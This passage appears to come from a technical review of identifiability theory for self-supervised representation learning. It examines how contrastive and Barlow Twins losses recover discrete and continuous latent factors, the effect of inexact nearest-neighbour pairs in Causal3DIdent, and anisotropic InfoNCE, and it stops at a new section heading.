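Suppose an encoder outputs only the class and places the seven classes far apart. About 18 of the 127 false candidates share the observation's class, and the encoder cannot tell them from the true partner. If the similarity score can range widely enough to rule out the other classes, the encoder spreads its probability evenly over the true partner and these false candidates, which gives an average loss of about 2.93. No encoder can achieve a lower InfoNCE loss, because the partner's style is independent of the observation's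 and so does not help identify the partner. The theorem's loss for the same encoder is infinite.

The losses differ because they measure spread at different resolutions. Differential entropy depends on arbitrarily fine detail, so seven isolated points count as infinitely concentrated. InfoNCE compares outputs through a similarity score with a fixed temperature, which blurs fine detail, so seven well-separated points count as reasonably spread out. When content is discrete, it is therefore an advantage that InfoNCE approximates the theorem's loss poorly.

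For their image experiments, Yao and colleagues used the Barlow Twins loss, which replaces the entropy term with the cross-correlation target described earlier. Each output should correlate perfectly with its counterpart in the other view and not at all with the other outputs. When the class is the only content and the styles are independent, perfect correlation across views forces each output to be a function of the class. With seven classes, at most six non-constant functions of the class can be mutually uncorrelated. With exactly six outputs, the loss can therefore reach zero, and every pair of encoders that reaches zero separates all seven classes and excludes style. The theorem's own loss does not provide this "all and only" guarantee. With fewer outputs, some solutions may merge classes, and with more, the loss cannot reach zero.

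A perfect class score is therefore evidence for the method but not for Theorem 3.2, whose assumptions exclude classes and whose loss, taken literally, favours encoders that keep some style. The score would also be a weak test of the theorem's conclusion, because it measures only whether the class can be predicted from the output. The encoder that spreads each class over a seventh of the interval would also score perfectly. A stricter test would hold the class fixed and try to predict the style from the output. The R² would be zero for an encoder whose output contains only the class, and one for the spread-out encoder.

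Classes are not always recovered best. In one experiment by Yao and colleagues on Multimodal3DIdent, where object position is also discrete, the views shared both shape and position. The representation scored 1.00 on horizontal and vertical position but 0.82 on shape. When position also changed between views, the shape score returned to 1.00. One possible reason is that the combinations of shape and position far outnumber the encoder's eight outputs. Barlow Twins can then reach zero loss with functions that merge some shapes, since the loss does not favour shape over position.

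### Classes as components of a mixture

The two-view example also suggests how to define a class without a density. Pictures of the same class have the same distribution of partners. If this distribution differs between classes, one can recover the classes by grouping pictures that share a distribution. The mixing functions must be invertible and the styles independent given the class, but nothing has to be smooth.

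Without pairs, the data follow a *finite mixture*, p(x) = Σ π_k p_k(x), where π_k is the probability of class k and p_k is the distribution of its pictures. Recovering the classes means recovering the terms of this sum, which are not unique without restrictions on the p_k. For instance, a uniform distribution on the unit interval is also an equal mixture of uniform distributions on its left and right halves.

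One remedy is to assume a parametric family, such as Gaussians. The other is to assume that several observed variables are independent of one another given the class. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2009) develops this approach from a theorem by Joseph Kruskal about three variables with finitely many values. Each variable has a table whose K columns are its distributions under the K classes. The Kruskal rank of a table is the largest r for which every set of r columns is linearly independent. If the three ranks add up to at least 2K + 2, the joint distribution determines the class probabilities and all three tables, apart from the order of the classes. With seven classes, the threshold is 16, which two tables of rank 7 and one of rank 2 reach. Rank 2 only requires that no two classes give the third variable the same distribution. The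 paper extends the method to more variables and to continuous ones with no assumed parametric form.

Identification takes more variables when the condition on them is weaker. *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (2018) studies variables that separate the classes but need not be linearly independent. In the worst case, identifying K classes takes 2K − 1 variables that separate them in the paper's strong sense, or 13 variables for seven classes. Under a weaker notion of separation, 2K variables are enough.

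These results recover a single class label, but a scene may contain several discrete factors. *Learning latent causal graphs via mixture oracles* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2021) shows how to separate the label into these factors by counting mixture components. Suppose that one observed variable depends on a shape with three values and another on a background with two. Their separate distributions are mixtures of three and two components, and their joint distribution has six, the product. If both variables depended on the same three-valued shape, the joint distribution would have only three. From such counts and the weights of the components, one can work out how many hidden factors there are, how many values each takes and which observed variables it affects.

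The method needs an oracle that returns the components for any set of observed variables, and such an oracle exists if the mixture is identifiable. In practice, Kivva and colleagues use clustering algorithms such as K-means. They also assume that every combination of factor values has positive probability and that no factor's set of affected variables contains another's. The second assumption, called the *subset condition*, is plausible for survey questions or laboratory tests, each of which measures a few traits. It fails for the pixels of a single rendered object, because shape and hue affect the same part of the picture.

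### Theories whose factors are all discrete

*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) proves a stronger result without an oracle. The hidden factors are binary and may cause one another. The observed variables can be continuous, counts or binary, and are independent given the factors. A matrix of zeros and ones records which factors affect which observed variables.

The theorem asks for enough variables and enough variety among them. Each factor must affect two variables reserved for it, which may depend on other factors as well, and at least one further variable. For K factors this takes at least 2K + 1 variables. The subset condition must hold, every combination of factor values must have positive probability, and a variable must respond more strongly when all the factors that affect it are present than when any is absent. For almost all parameter values, the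 data then determine the model up to the names of the factors. (The arrows between factors are determined only as far as conditional independence can orient them.)

The proof shows why discreteness can help. Take three binary factors, which have eight joint states. A Kruskal argument first shows that any rival model with the same data distribution must be a relabelling of these states, which leaves 8! = 40,320 candidates. The subset condition eliminates all but 48 of them, which reorder the factors or swap the meanings of 0 and 1. The condition on stronger responses rules out the swaps and leaves the six orderings of the factors. A continuous model has infinitely many smooth reparametrisations to exclude, and the best theorems usually leave an arbitrary rescaling of each coordinate. Zhang and colleagues argue that the values of a continuous coordinate therefore have no stable meaning, unlike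 "present" and "absent".

The theorem extends to factors with more than two levels if the levels are ordered. A seven-level factor and a four-level factor together need at least 11 observed variables. A corollary covers unordered categories, such as shapes. It leaves only the order of factors with equally many categories and the names of the categories ambiguous. The corollary requires every observed variable to respond differently to each combination of the factors that affect it. It compares only models that are relabellings of one another, so a full guarantee also needs a noise model whose effect can be undone, such as additive Gaussian noise.

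Neither version covers Causal3DIdent. With no continuous factors in the model, rotation would have to be treated as noise that is independent across observed variables, but rotating a teapot changes thousands of pixels together.

Questionnaires fit better. Zhang and colleagues apply their method to educational tests, where the hidden factors are skills that a student has or lacks. In *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026) analyse political surveys, treating countries or regions as domains. They assume that each combination of discrete factors has its own distribution of answers, which is the same in every domain, and that domains differ only in the proportions of the combinations. In World Values Survey data from 2017 to 2022, they found factors that they interpret as economic hardship, demographics and cultural conservatism. They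 contribute a Bayesian method that quantifies uncertainty about the factors and the causal links between them, and leave identifiability theorems to earlier work.

### Discrete and continuous factors together

Rendered images depend on both discrete and continuous factors, so a theory of them needs to include both. In *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024) write a picture as x = g(d, c), where d collects the discrete factors and c the continuous ones. They assume that c ranges over a closed, connected set and that, for each d, the map from c to x is continuous and has a continuous inverse. Varying c with d fixed then produces a connected set of pictures, and since g is invertible, the sets for different values of d never overlap. For example, all pictures of teapots lie in one set and all pictures of hares in another. They conclude that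 the distribution of pictures determines d up to relabelling, without paired views or a parametric family.

The argument also requires c to be bounded, which their condition does not include. Suppose c can be any non-negative number, d is 0 or 1, and x = d + c/(1 + c). The two sheets are then the intervals [0, 1) and [1, 2), which are disjoint but have no gap between them. If x is uniform over their union, a model that puts the boundary at 0.5 fits the data equally well and satisfies the same conditions. When c ranges over a closed and bounded set, the sheets are a positive distance apart and the argument works. The factors in 3DIdent have bounded ranges, so this is a minor restriction for rendered images. Occlusion is a greater concern, because an image in which the object is hidden lies on several sheets at once.

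So far, this recovers only the joint state of all the discrete factors. To separate the factors, Kong and colleagues use the counting method of Kivva and colleagues, with its subset condition. They suggest that the lowest-level concepts, such as a dog's ears and eyes, affect different parts of an image. They leave the continuous factors to future work.

Paired views can supply part of what is missing. Once the shape is known, all the remaining factors of Causal3DIdent are continuous, and Theorem 3.2 applies to each shape separately, subject to its other conditions. The shape no longer counts towards the content size. This gives a block of continuous content for each shape, but nothing makes these blocks consistent across shapes. As in the earlier example, the hue scale learned for hares may be reversed relative to the one for teapots.

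*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) keeps the continuous factors and uses the discrete one to identify them. The hidden vector follows a mixture of Gaussians, with the class as the mixture component, and the decoder is piecewise affine, as ReLU networks are. The density of a Gaussian mixture is analytic, so its values in any small region determine it everywhere. A match between two models on one affine piece therefore extends to the whole space. The continuous factors are identifiable up to an affine map, so hue and rotation may still be mixed linearly. The kinks that undermine Theorem 3.2 are not a problem here, but the Gaussian assumption is strong. Hue and rotation in 3DIdent have bounded ranges, while a Gaussian is unbounded. A Gaussian mixture with enough components can approximate almost any distribution, but the theorem requires the hidden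 vector to follow such a mixture exactly.

### Continuous factors recovered in steps

Some continuous factors are almost discrete. For example, people are usually upright or lying down and seldom lean at 45 degrees. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) uses sharp changes in the probability density of such factors to recover a coarse version of each one. The coarse version is the number of thresholds that the factor has passed. With thresholds at 0.5 and 2, the values 0.3, 1.7 and 3 become 0, 1 and 2.

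The thresholds come from jumps in the density of the factors. If a smooth invertible map h sends z to z′, the densities satisfy

p′(h(z)) = p(z) / |det Dh(z)|,

where Dh is the matrix of partial derivatives. The determinant is continuous and never zero, so it can neither create a jump nor remove one. A jump in the density of the factors therefore survives in the pictures and in any smooth invertible representation of them.

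Now suppose that the density jumps at a fixed hue for every rotation, and at a fixed rotation for every hue, so that the jumps form a grid of lines parallel to the axes. By the theorem, any smooth invertible encoder whose output density also has its jumps on such a grid recovers the cells of the original grid, up to the order and direction of the axes. The proof matches individual lines first, then the families of parallel lines, then the order of the lines within each family. The twist that makes ordinary nonlinear ICA unidentifiable does not meet the theorem's condition, because it bends the line on which hue is zero into a spiral through (−0.19, 0.46) and (−1, 0).

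The theorem allows the factors to depend on one another and the mixing function to be any diffeomorphism. But it does not determine positions inside a cell, because a small twist there would move none of the jumps. It requires at least one jump for every factor, a grid whose main lines cross all the lines in the other directions, and a connected range of factor values. The last condition allows for a person who sometimes leans at 45 degrees, but not for a factor with empty gaps between its values. Barin-Pacela and colleagues state that the result is not meant for truly discrete factors, so it does not cover object class.

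They found grid-like changes in the joint density of stellar magnitude and planet radius in NASA's exoplanet catalogue. However, density estimation from a finite sample smooths any true jump into a steep slope. Their method recovered the factors in an experiment with linear mixing, and they leave a tested method for nonlinear mixing to future work.

| Result | Factors covered | What it recovers | Main restriction |
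|---|---|---|---|
| Kivva and colleagues | Several discrete | Each factor, up to its labels | Identifiable mixture; subset condition |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several discrete | Each factor, up to order | Observed variables independent given the factors |
| Kong and colleagues | Discrete and continuous | The discrete factors only | Invertible mixing; subset condition to separate factors |
| *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* | Continuous, grouped by a class | The continuous factors, up to an affine map | Gaussian within each class; piecewise affine decoder |
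| Barin-Pacela and colleagues | Continuous with density jumps | A coarse version of each factor | True jumps along every axis |

### Scoring a factor that has no order

Correlation, a common score, can be low even when an encoder recovers a categorical factor. In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) compared SlowVAE, their autoencoder for pairs of video frames, with PCL, an older contrastive method. One test set contains hearts, ellipses and squares, coded as consecutive numbers. PCL's output had a high correlation with shape and SlowVAE's a low one, yet plots showed that SlowVAE separated the three shapes more clearly, but in a different order from the numeric codes.

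The numbering of the shapes has a large effect even when there are only three. If an encoder gives each shape its own evenly spaced value, the absolute correlation between these values and the numeric codes is 1 when the order matches or is exactly reversed, and 0.5 for the other four of the six orders. With seven shapes in random order, the root-mean-square correlation is only 0.41. The MCC includes these correlations, so an arbitrary numbering can change the ranking of two methods.

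Klindt and colleagues suggest taking the highest correlation over all numberings of the categories, but note that trying every numbering becomes impractical as the number of categories grows. Seven categories can be numbered in 5,040 ways, and the data set Cars3D has 183 categories. If the categories are equally frequent, numbering them in order of their average output always gives the highest correlation, so the search is unnecessary.

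Shape also changes what the other factors mean. An ellipse looks the same after half a turn and a square after a quarter turn, but the data set gives these identical pictures different rotation labels. No encoder can recover these labels from the picture, so a low rotation score may reflect the labelling more than the encoder.

Yao and colleagues avoid the ordering problem by predicting discrete factors with logistic regression, which treats the classes as unordered. Another option is to report the share of an output's variance that lies between classes. Neither method would detect the flaw in the encoder that spreads seven classes over the unit interval. Its output determines the style variable exactly, but its class accuracy is perfect and 98% of the output's variance lies between classes.

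## Finite image sets and pairs that do not match exactly

The theorem assumes that the two pictures in a pair have identical values for the factors they share. In these experiments, this holds for class but not for the continuous factors, because two pictures from a fixed collection almost never have exactly the same hue, position and rotation.

### Making a pair from stored images

3DIdent and Causal3DIdent store each picture with its latent values. To make two views that share everything except the hues, for example, Yao and colleagues copy the latent values of a stored picture and replace the hues with new values drawn uniformly from the allowed range of −1 to 1. They then search the collection for the picture whose latent values are closest to these target values and use it as the second view. They make a third view the same way, with another subset of factors.

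The search minimises the total distance over all the factors, so it can choose a picture that is slightly wrong in both position and rotation over one with exactly the right rotation and a very wrong position. The error therefore spreads over all the factors. This does no harm to the new hues, which were random anyway, but it also shifts the object's position and rotation, which the views should share.

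### How far away the nearest picture lies

If n points are scattered uniformly in a unit cube of d dimensions, one for each factor, a ball of radius r around a target contains n V_d r^d points on average, where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The nearest point lies roughly where this number reaches one, at a distance of about (n V_d)^(−1/d). For a fixed number of factors, the distance shrinks only as n^(−1/d).

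3DIdent has 250,000 training pictures with ten independent, uniform factors. In the cube of factor values, the average distance to the nearest picture is then about a quarter of the side, or 0.08 of the side per factor.

| Continuous factors | Pictures | Average distance | Typical error per factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 250,000 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 250,000 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 250,000 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
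| 10 | 36,000 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 256 million | 0.12 | 0.04 |

In ten dimensions, halving the distance takes 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as many pictures. Matching the accuracy of the three-factor case would take nearly 10²⁰.

These figures are slightly optimistic because they ignore the boundary of the cube. In ten dimensions, only about one target in a thousand is more than 0.25 away from every face. Near a face, part of the ball lies outside the cube and contains no pictures, so the nearest picture tends to be further away. By a rough estimate, this raises the average distance for 3DIdent from 0.25 to 0.27.

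Causal3DIdent has the same ten continuous factors but seven classes of object. For the views to share a class, the search has to be limited to images of that class. If 250,000 images are split evenly among the classes, each search has about 36,000 candidates, which is the case in the fourth row of the table.

The factors of Causal3DIdent are also unevenly distributed, which makes the error systematic. Hares, for example, tend to match their background. If the target combines a hare's old hue with a new background, the combination may be rare, and most of the nearby pictures show hares that match better. The hare's hue in the second view therefore tends to shift towards the one usual for the new background, by roughly an eighth of the gap between the two. The error in a shared factor then depends on how the style changed.

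Still, the mismatch is modest. A uniform factor on the unit interval has a standard deviation of 0.29, so two copies that differ by about 0.08 have a correlation of about 0.96.

### What the proof loses

The proof of Theorem 3.2 starts from encoders with zero loss, which no longer exist when pairs are inexact. Encoders that output a shared hue give slightly different values for the two members of a pair, and encoders that output only the class have infinite loss. The minimum loss is therefore above zero, and no minimiser has the exact invariance that the rest of the proof uses.

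When pairs do not match exactly, content also changes between views, so encoders that depend on content produce different outputs for the two views, just as encoders that depend on style do. Content and style then differ only in how much they change.

Suppose one shared factor has a typical error of 0.08 and one style factor changes completely, with both uniform on the unit interval. The outputs differ by 0.06 on average when the encoders output the shared factor, and by 0.33 when they output the style factor. The loss is still much lower for the shared factor. But if an experimenter changed the style factor by less than the matching error, the loss would be lower for the style factor.

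Inexact pairs also reduce the penalty for small leaks of style. Suppose the encoders output the shared factor plus 5% of the style factor. This leak adds about 0.017 to the average disagreement with exact pairs, but only about 0.002 with inexact pairs, because the existing disagreement masks most of it. For small leaks, the penalty is proportional to the leak when pairs are exact and to its square when they are inexact. With inexact pairs, an encoder can therefore come very close to the minimum and still carry some style.

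### What the encoders recovered

Yao and colleagues tested the theorem on three views of Causal3DIdent. They trained a ResNet-18 encoder with eight outputs for 300,000 iterations, using the Barlow Twins loss, batches of 128 and three random seeds. R² for class was 1.00 for all seven combinations of changed hues, positions and rotations.

The table shows four of the seven conditions, and an asterisk marks each factor that the views were meant to share. The second column gives the R² that a perfect regression would reach from the class alone. This value is calculated from the data set's published recipe, assuming that the seven classes are equally common.

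| Factor | From class alone | Hues changed | Positions changed | Rotations changed | All three changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 1.00 | 1.00* | 1.00* | 1.00* | 1.00* |
| Object position, x | 0 | 0.76* | 0.00 | 0.11* | 0.00 |
| Object position, y | 0.46 | 0.56* | 0.46 | 0.50* | 0.42 |
| Object position, z | 0 | 0.00* | 0.00 | 0.00* | 0.00 |
| Spotlight position | 0 | 0.82* | 0.00 | 0.06* | 0.00 |
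| Object hue | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.32* | 0.31* | 0.25 |
| Spotlight hue | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00* | 0.00* | 0.00 |
| Background hue | 0 | 0.00 | 0.92* | 0.83* | 0.00 |
| Object rotations (three angles) | 0.28 | 0.25 to 0.27* | 0.26 to 0.29* | 0.06 to 0.27 | 0.01 to 0.26 |

The scores for object hue and rotation are about what a representation of the class alone would give. Each class in Causal3DIdent has its own typical rotations, and four of the seven have a typical hue, so a regression can partly predict both from the class. Object hue scores about the same whether the views share it (0.31 and 0.32) or not (0.25 and 0.27). There is little sign that the encoders recorded the object's hue or rotation at all.

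Besides class, the representations also encoded the spotlight's position and the object's x-position when the hues changed, and the background hue in the next two conditions. The score for the object's y-position rose to 0.56 because the spotlight's position influences the object's. The score for the z-position was zero even when the views shared it.

### Whether inexact matching explains the failures

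Yao and colleagues suspect that inexact matches are to blame, and one observation supports this. Class is the only factor the views can share exactly, and the only one the encoders always recover. But scores for the continuous factors range from 0.00 to 0.92, even though the search treats these factors alike and their matching errors should therefore be similar in size. The clearest case is the spotlight's position, which the views share with the same kind of matching error whether the hues or the rotations change. Its score is 0.82 when the hues change and 0.06 when the rotations change.

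On 3DIdent, which shows only teapots, an encoder trained with the true factors as labels reached an R² of 0.987 over all ten factors. It could not have done so if several factors were invisible in the images, which suggests that the failed factors were not simply hard to see. A contrastive encoder trained without labels, on nearest-neighbour pairs from the same collection, reached 0.967, so a finite collection with inexact pairs does not necessarily prevent good recovery. However, that encoder's loss was designed for pairs in which every factor varies a little, so the matching error only added to variation that the loss already allowed for. Having a single object class probably helped too, because the same rotation looks different on a hare and on a teapot.

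Circular variables are an unlikely cause, because the rotation angles cover only half a turn. Object hue and background hue use the same colour scale, but only the background hue is recovered.

The loss and the small number of outputs are more promising explanations. In the earlier study that introduced Causal3DIdent, encoders were trained with InfoNCE on two views, also with nearest-neighbour pairs and eight outputs. When the rotations changed, the R² for the spotlight's position was 0.90, compared with 0.06 for Yao and colleagues. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the loss, the number of views and how new values were drawn. But since both used inexact pairs, inexact matching cannot by itself explain the lower score.

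The same earlier experiment also measured R² in a hidden layer of 100 units just before the output. When the hues changed, R² for the object's z-position was 0.15 at the output but 0.88 in the hidden layer. For the rotations it was about 0.3 at the output and about 0.7 in the hidden layer. The network had therefore extracted these factors from the picture and then dropped them in its last step. This does not show that the loss favoured keeping them, since the hidden layer also retained a good deal of style.

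The Barlow Twins loss may explain why they are dropped. Six uncorrelated functions of the class can meet its target of perfect correlation across views, while a function of an inexactly matched factor reaches perhaps 0.95. The loss is therefore lowest when six of the eight outputs encode class, which leaves two for everything else. This fits the table, where at most two continuous factors per condition rise far above what class alone explains.

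If this account is right, inexact matching matters indirectly, by making every continuous factor less likely than class to be encoded in the outputs. Exact pairs would remove that disadvantage, but the loss would still accept any eight uncorrelated functions of the content, so the outputs could still omit some factors.

The account does not explain every result. When hues and positions both change, the rotations are the only continuous content, so two outputs should be free for them. But the R² values for the rotations are 0.07, 0.18 and 0.12, all lower than the 0.28 that class alone would give. The same representation predicts the class perfectly, so the regression must have missed information that the representation contains, and part of the apparent failure comes from the evaluation.

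The scores vary little between seeds, with standard deviations of at most 0.03, so chance variation in training is an unlikely cause. All the runs could still share a flaw, such as sampling error from estimating correlations in batches of 128.

A direct test would train the same encoders on pairs rendered with exactly equal content and change nothing else. Yao and colleagues report no such test. On the existing evidence, inexact matching probably contributes to the failures but is not their main cause.

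### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to change the search, which requires no new pictures. The new hues in the target are random, so the second view does not need to match them. If the search compares only the factors that the views should share, seven factors remain when the three hues change, and the typical error falls from 0.08 to 0.05. If the views share only the three rotations, it falls to about 0.005. The search has to exclude the original picture, though, and it always returns the same partner for a given picture unless it chooses among several near matches, which raises the error again. The partner's style also follows the distribution in the collection, so a hare with a given hue will mostly appear with backgrounds that are common for that hue.

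Rendering the second view from the target removes the error, but requires the renderer and a lot of computation. Making 3DIdent took about 150 hours on one graphics card, or roughly two seconds per picture. The training run described above used 38 million examples with three views each. Rendering two new views for every example would take about 43,000 hours, or nearly five years, on that card. Rendering two partners once for each of 250,000 pictures would take about 300 hours per condition. These pairs would match exactly, but the data would still be finite, and training would reuse the same pairs many times.

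Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, build a theory on pairs made in this way. In their main example, an agent moves balls around a scene, and the learner sees pictures from just before and just after each move. A move adds a fixed vector δ_k to the latent factors z, so the two pictures are g(z) and g(z + δ_k), where g is the mixing function. The learner does not know δ_k. It trains an encoder f, together with guesses δ′_k, to satisfy

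f(x̃_k) = f(x) + δ′_k,

where x is the picture before the move and x̃_k the picture after it. An encoder that always outputs zero would satisfy this with guesses of zero, so the guesses must span the whole latent space.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that the encoder recovers every factor up to order, scale and a constant offset if there are as many moves as factors, the moves are linearly independent, each move changes a single factor, and each guess changes a single coordinate. The proof needs some regularity conditions, but the factors can depend on one another in any way. This result is much stronger than block-identifiability. If the moves are linearly independent but change several factors each, and the learner does not use sparsity, the guarantee weakens to recovery up to an invertible linear map plus an offset.

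Nearest-neighbour pairs would undermine the sparsity that this result depends on. In 3DIdent, searching for a picture with one changed factor would typically also change each of the other nine by 0.08, or about 0.24 in total, which can be as large as the intended change. The method therefore needs an environment in which someone can act. Its basic version also needs the same set of moves in every scene, though an extension allows one move per scene if neighbouring scenes receive sufficiently varied moves. Simulators and some robots can meet these requirements, unlike an archive of photographs. The theory also assumes continuous factors, so it does not cover a change of shape.

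Image sets built on a complete grid offer another way to get exact pairs. MPI3D contains every combination of its discretised factor values, so a target made of grid values always has an exact match. But all the factors are then discrete, which breaks a different assumption of Theorem 3.2. Exact pairs are also not enough for good results. Yao and colleagues trained encoders on pairs from MPI3D and 3DIdent and measured how far each coordinate depends on a single factor. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores were 0.42 on MPI3D and 0.30 on 3DIdent.

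A last option is to accept inexact pairs and use a loss that allows for the mismatch. The contrastive encoder that reached an R² of 0.967 on 3DIdent treated each image's partner as a noisy copy in which every factor moves a little. Such a loss requires assumptions about the noise and the space of factors. In the same experiment, R² fell to 0.657 when the outputs were forced onto a sphere, although the factors fill a box. The simplest version also assumes equal noise in every factor, which is wrong when some factors are content and others change completely. A loss can instead learn a separate amount of variation for each factor.

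## Pairs made by image augmentation

A loss that learns how much each factor varies is most useful when nobody can choose the latent values, as is normal in self-supervised training. Photographs come without a record of their factors, so a learner cannot change a lamp's position and look up the matching picture. Practitioners instead use *augmentation*, in which they make two random edits of the same picture and treat the results as a pair of views. SimCLR, a widely used method, crops, flips and blurs the picture and distorts its colours.

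### How edits to the pixels move the factors

Augmentations act on pixels and correspond only loosely to the changes in latent factors that the theorems describe. Cropping a picture of a hare and enlarging the result changes the hare's apparent position and size together, and may cut off the patch of ground that the spotlight illuminates. A colour change shifts the hues of the hare, the background and the light at once. Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* that changing the brightness of all pixels does not reproduce how lighting differs between indoor and outdoor scenes. Some edited pictures may not match any setting of the factors, although the theorems assume that the mixing function generates every view.

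Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem requires all factors to vary equally, and von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem requires some factors not to vary at all. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025) argue in *InfoNCE* that augmentation meets neither condition. A crop may keep only a few pixels and change some factors drastically, blurring moderately changes sharpness, and factors related to the class hardly change. They expect the amount of variation to lie on a continuum across factors.

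The content theorem therefore guarantees little here. There is no content to recover if every factor changes slightly, and if only the class stays fixed, the content is discrete, which the theorem does not cover.

Ordinary InfoNCE has a related problem. Most implementations scale each output to length one and measure similarity by cosine, which penalises disagreement equally in every direction, so an encoder can lower its loss by shrinking the directions that vary most.

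Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, prove this for the extreme case in which pairs share some factors u exactly and differ in the others, v. They start from an encoder that recovers all the factors, multiply v by a number slightly below one, and rescale the output to length one. Paired outputs move closer together in proportion to the shrinkage. The outputs also become less evenly spread, but this adds negligibly to the loss when the shrinkage is small, because the outputs were perfectly uniform to begin with. The distorted encoder therefore has a lower loss than any encoder that preserves the geometry of the factors.

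In their experiments, they placed the factors on a sphere in three dimensions and held one coordinate fixed within each pair. The linear R² of a standard network fell from about 1.0 to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of five mixing functions, and to 0.72 for the fifth. One of the four was the identity, so the network received the true factors as input and still returned a distorted version. Encoders built to mirror the inverse of the mixing function scored at least 0.88 with the same loss and the same kind of pairs. The low scores are consistent with the content theorem, which guarantees only an invertible function of the fixed factor.

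### A loss with a weight for each factor

Rusak and colleagues change the loss to allow for unequal variation. They assume that the latent vector z is uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions and that its partner z⁺ has the density

p(z⁺ | z) ∝ exp(−Σⱼ λⱼ (zⱼ⁺ − zⱼ)²).

Each λⱼ is a positive *concentration*. Factor j stays close to its original value when λⱼ is high, as content does, and varies widely when λⱼ is low, as style does. If all the concentrations are equal, the distribution is the von Mises–Fisher distribution of the earlier theorem. Exact invariance would need an infinite concentration, so the content–style model is a limiting case that the new theorem doesn't cover.

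Their loss, AnInfoNCE (for "anisotropic InfoNCE"), keeps the matching task of InfoNCE but scores a candidate partner x′ for the observation x by minus the weighted distance

d(x, x′) = Σⱼ λ̂ⱼ (fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x′))²,

where f is the encoder. Training adjusts the weights λ̂ⱼ along with f. The theorem also assumes that the false candidates are uniform on the sphere, that the mixing function is continuous and invertible, and that the encoder is continuous with outputs on a sphere of the same dimension.

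Under these assumptions, every global minimiser of the loss recovers the concentrations up to order, and the factors up to order and a rotation or reflection within each group of factors with equal concentrations. For example, if hue and rotation have the same concentration, the learned coordinates may mix them linearly. If all the concentrations differ, each coordinate equals one factor up to sign. This guarantee is much stronger than block-identifiability.

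The proof first finds the best possible guesser for the partner task. Given an observation, this guesser gives each candidate a probability proportional to its density as a partner divided by its density as a false candidate. InfoNCE losses convert similarity scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so the loss is lowest when the score equals the logarithm of this ratio, plus a term that depends only on the observation. False candidates are uniform, so the ratio depends on the candidate only through the partner density. Setting the candidate equal to the observation shows that the extra term is zero once the normalising constants are absorbed into it. With h = f ∘ g for the map from true factors to outputs (g is the mixing function here), every minimiser satisfies

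Σⱼ λ̂ⱼ (hⱼ(z′) − hⱼ(z))² = Σⱼ λⱼ (z′ⱼ − zⱼ)²

for every pair of points z and z′. An encoder that inverts the mixing function and uses the true concentrations satisfies this equation, so the minimum is attainable.

The second step solves the equation by stretching each axis by the square root of its weight, which turns both sides into ordinary squared distances. A map that preserves all distances is a rotation or reflection followed by a shift, so h is linear apart from a constant. The constant must be zero because h sends the opposite points z and −z to outputs of length one. A linear map that keeps every point of the sphere at length one is a rotation or reflection, so h is one too.

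Unequal concentrations then rule out most rotations. Suppose the concentration is 5 for hue and 25 for rotation angle, and an encoder turns the two axes by 45 degrees. A small step δ should contribute 5δ² to the distance if it is in hue and 25δ² if it is in angle. In the turned coordinates, either step contributes (λ̂₁ + λ̂₂)δ²/2, so no choice of the weights λ̂₁ and λ̂₂ can match both.

This proof holds for any number of false candidates, while the result of Zimmermann and colleagues needs infinitely many. It also requires only continuity, so the kinks in ReLU networks are not a problem, and it does not use the invertibility step that fails in Theorem 3.2.

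### What the guarantee costs

This requires a much more specific model of the data. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) explains that this is a general problem, because the similarity in the loss must use the same metric as the distribution of partners. A contrastive loss therefore identifies only the generative model it was built for.

The uniform distribution on the sphere matters because unequal variation separates the factors only when the learner also knows the shape of the space they fill. Suppose hue varies between partners with a standard deviation of 0.1 and rotation with 0.2, both with independent Gaussian noise. Halving the rotation coordinate makes the two noises equal. Because the Gaussian is then rotationally symmetric, coordinates that mix hue and rotation describe the noise as well as the original ones do. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith,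 2026) proves that this ambiguity remains when the model places no restriction on the average factor values of each picture. AnInfoNCE excludes it because halving one axis would turn the sphere into an ellipsoid.

Restricting the encoder's outputs to a sphere is also why the loss needs learned weights. An encoder with unrestricted outputs could stretch each axis itself, and plain InfoNCE with Euclidean distance would then recover the factors up to a linear map. In simulations by Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues with unequal variation, InfoNCE and AnInfoNCE had R² scores of 0.997 and 0.996 with unrestricted outputs, and 0.951 and 0.961 with outputs on a sphere. The simulated factors were Gaussian, so neither case fits the theorem exactly.

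### Pairs drawn from the assumed process

Rusak and colleagues first tested the loss on data that meet the assumptions. They drew ten factors on a sphere, gave five of them a concentration of 5, and varied the concentration of the other five. They then mixed the factors with an invertible network. AnInfoNCE recovered both groups with high R² over a wide range of concentrations. InfoNCE recovered almost nothing of the more variable group, with an R² near zero.

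They then replaced the mixing function with the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a few numbers and rebuild them. They trained it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The true factors were still known because the decoder generated each image from sampled factors. When the ten concentrations ranged from 5 to 50, AnInfoNCE reached an R² of 0.997 and InfoNCE 0.774. When they ranged from 5 to 200, the scores were 0.996 and 0.763, although the learned weights were too low for true concentrations above about 100.

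### Pairs made by augmentation

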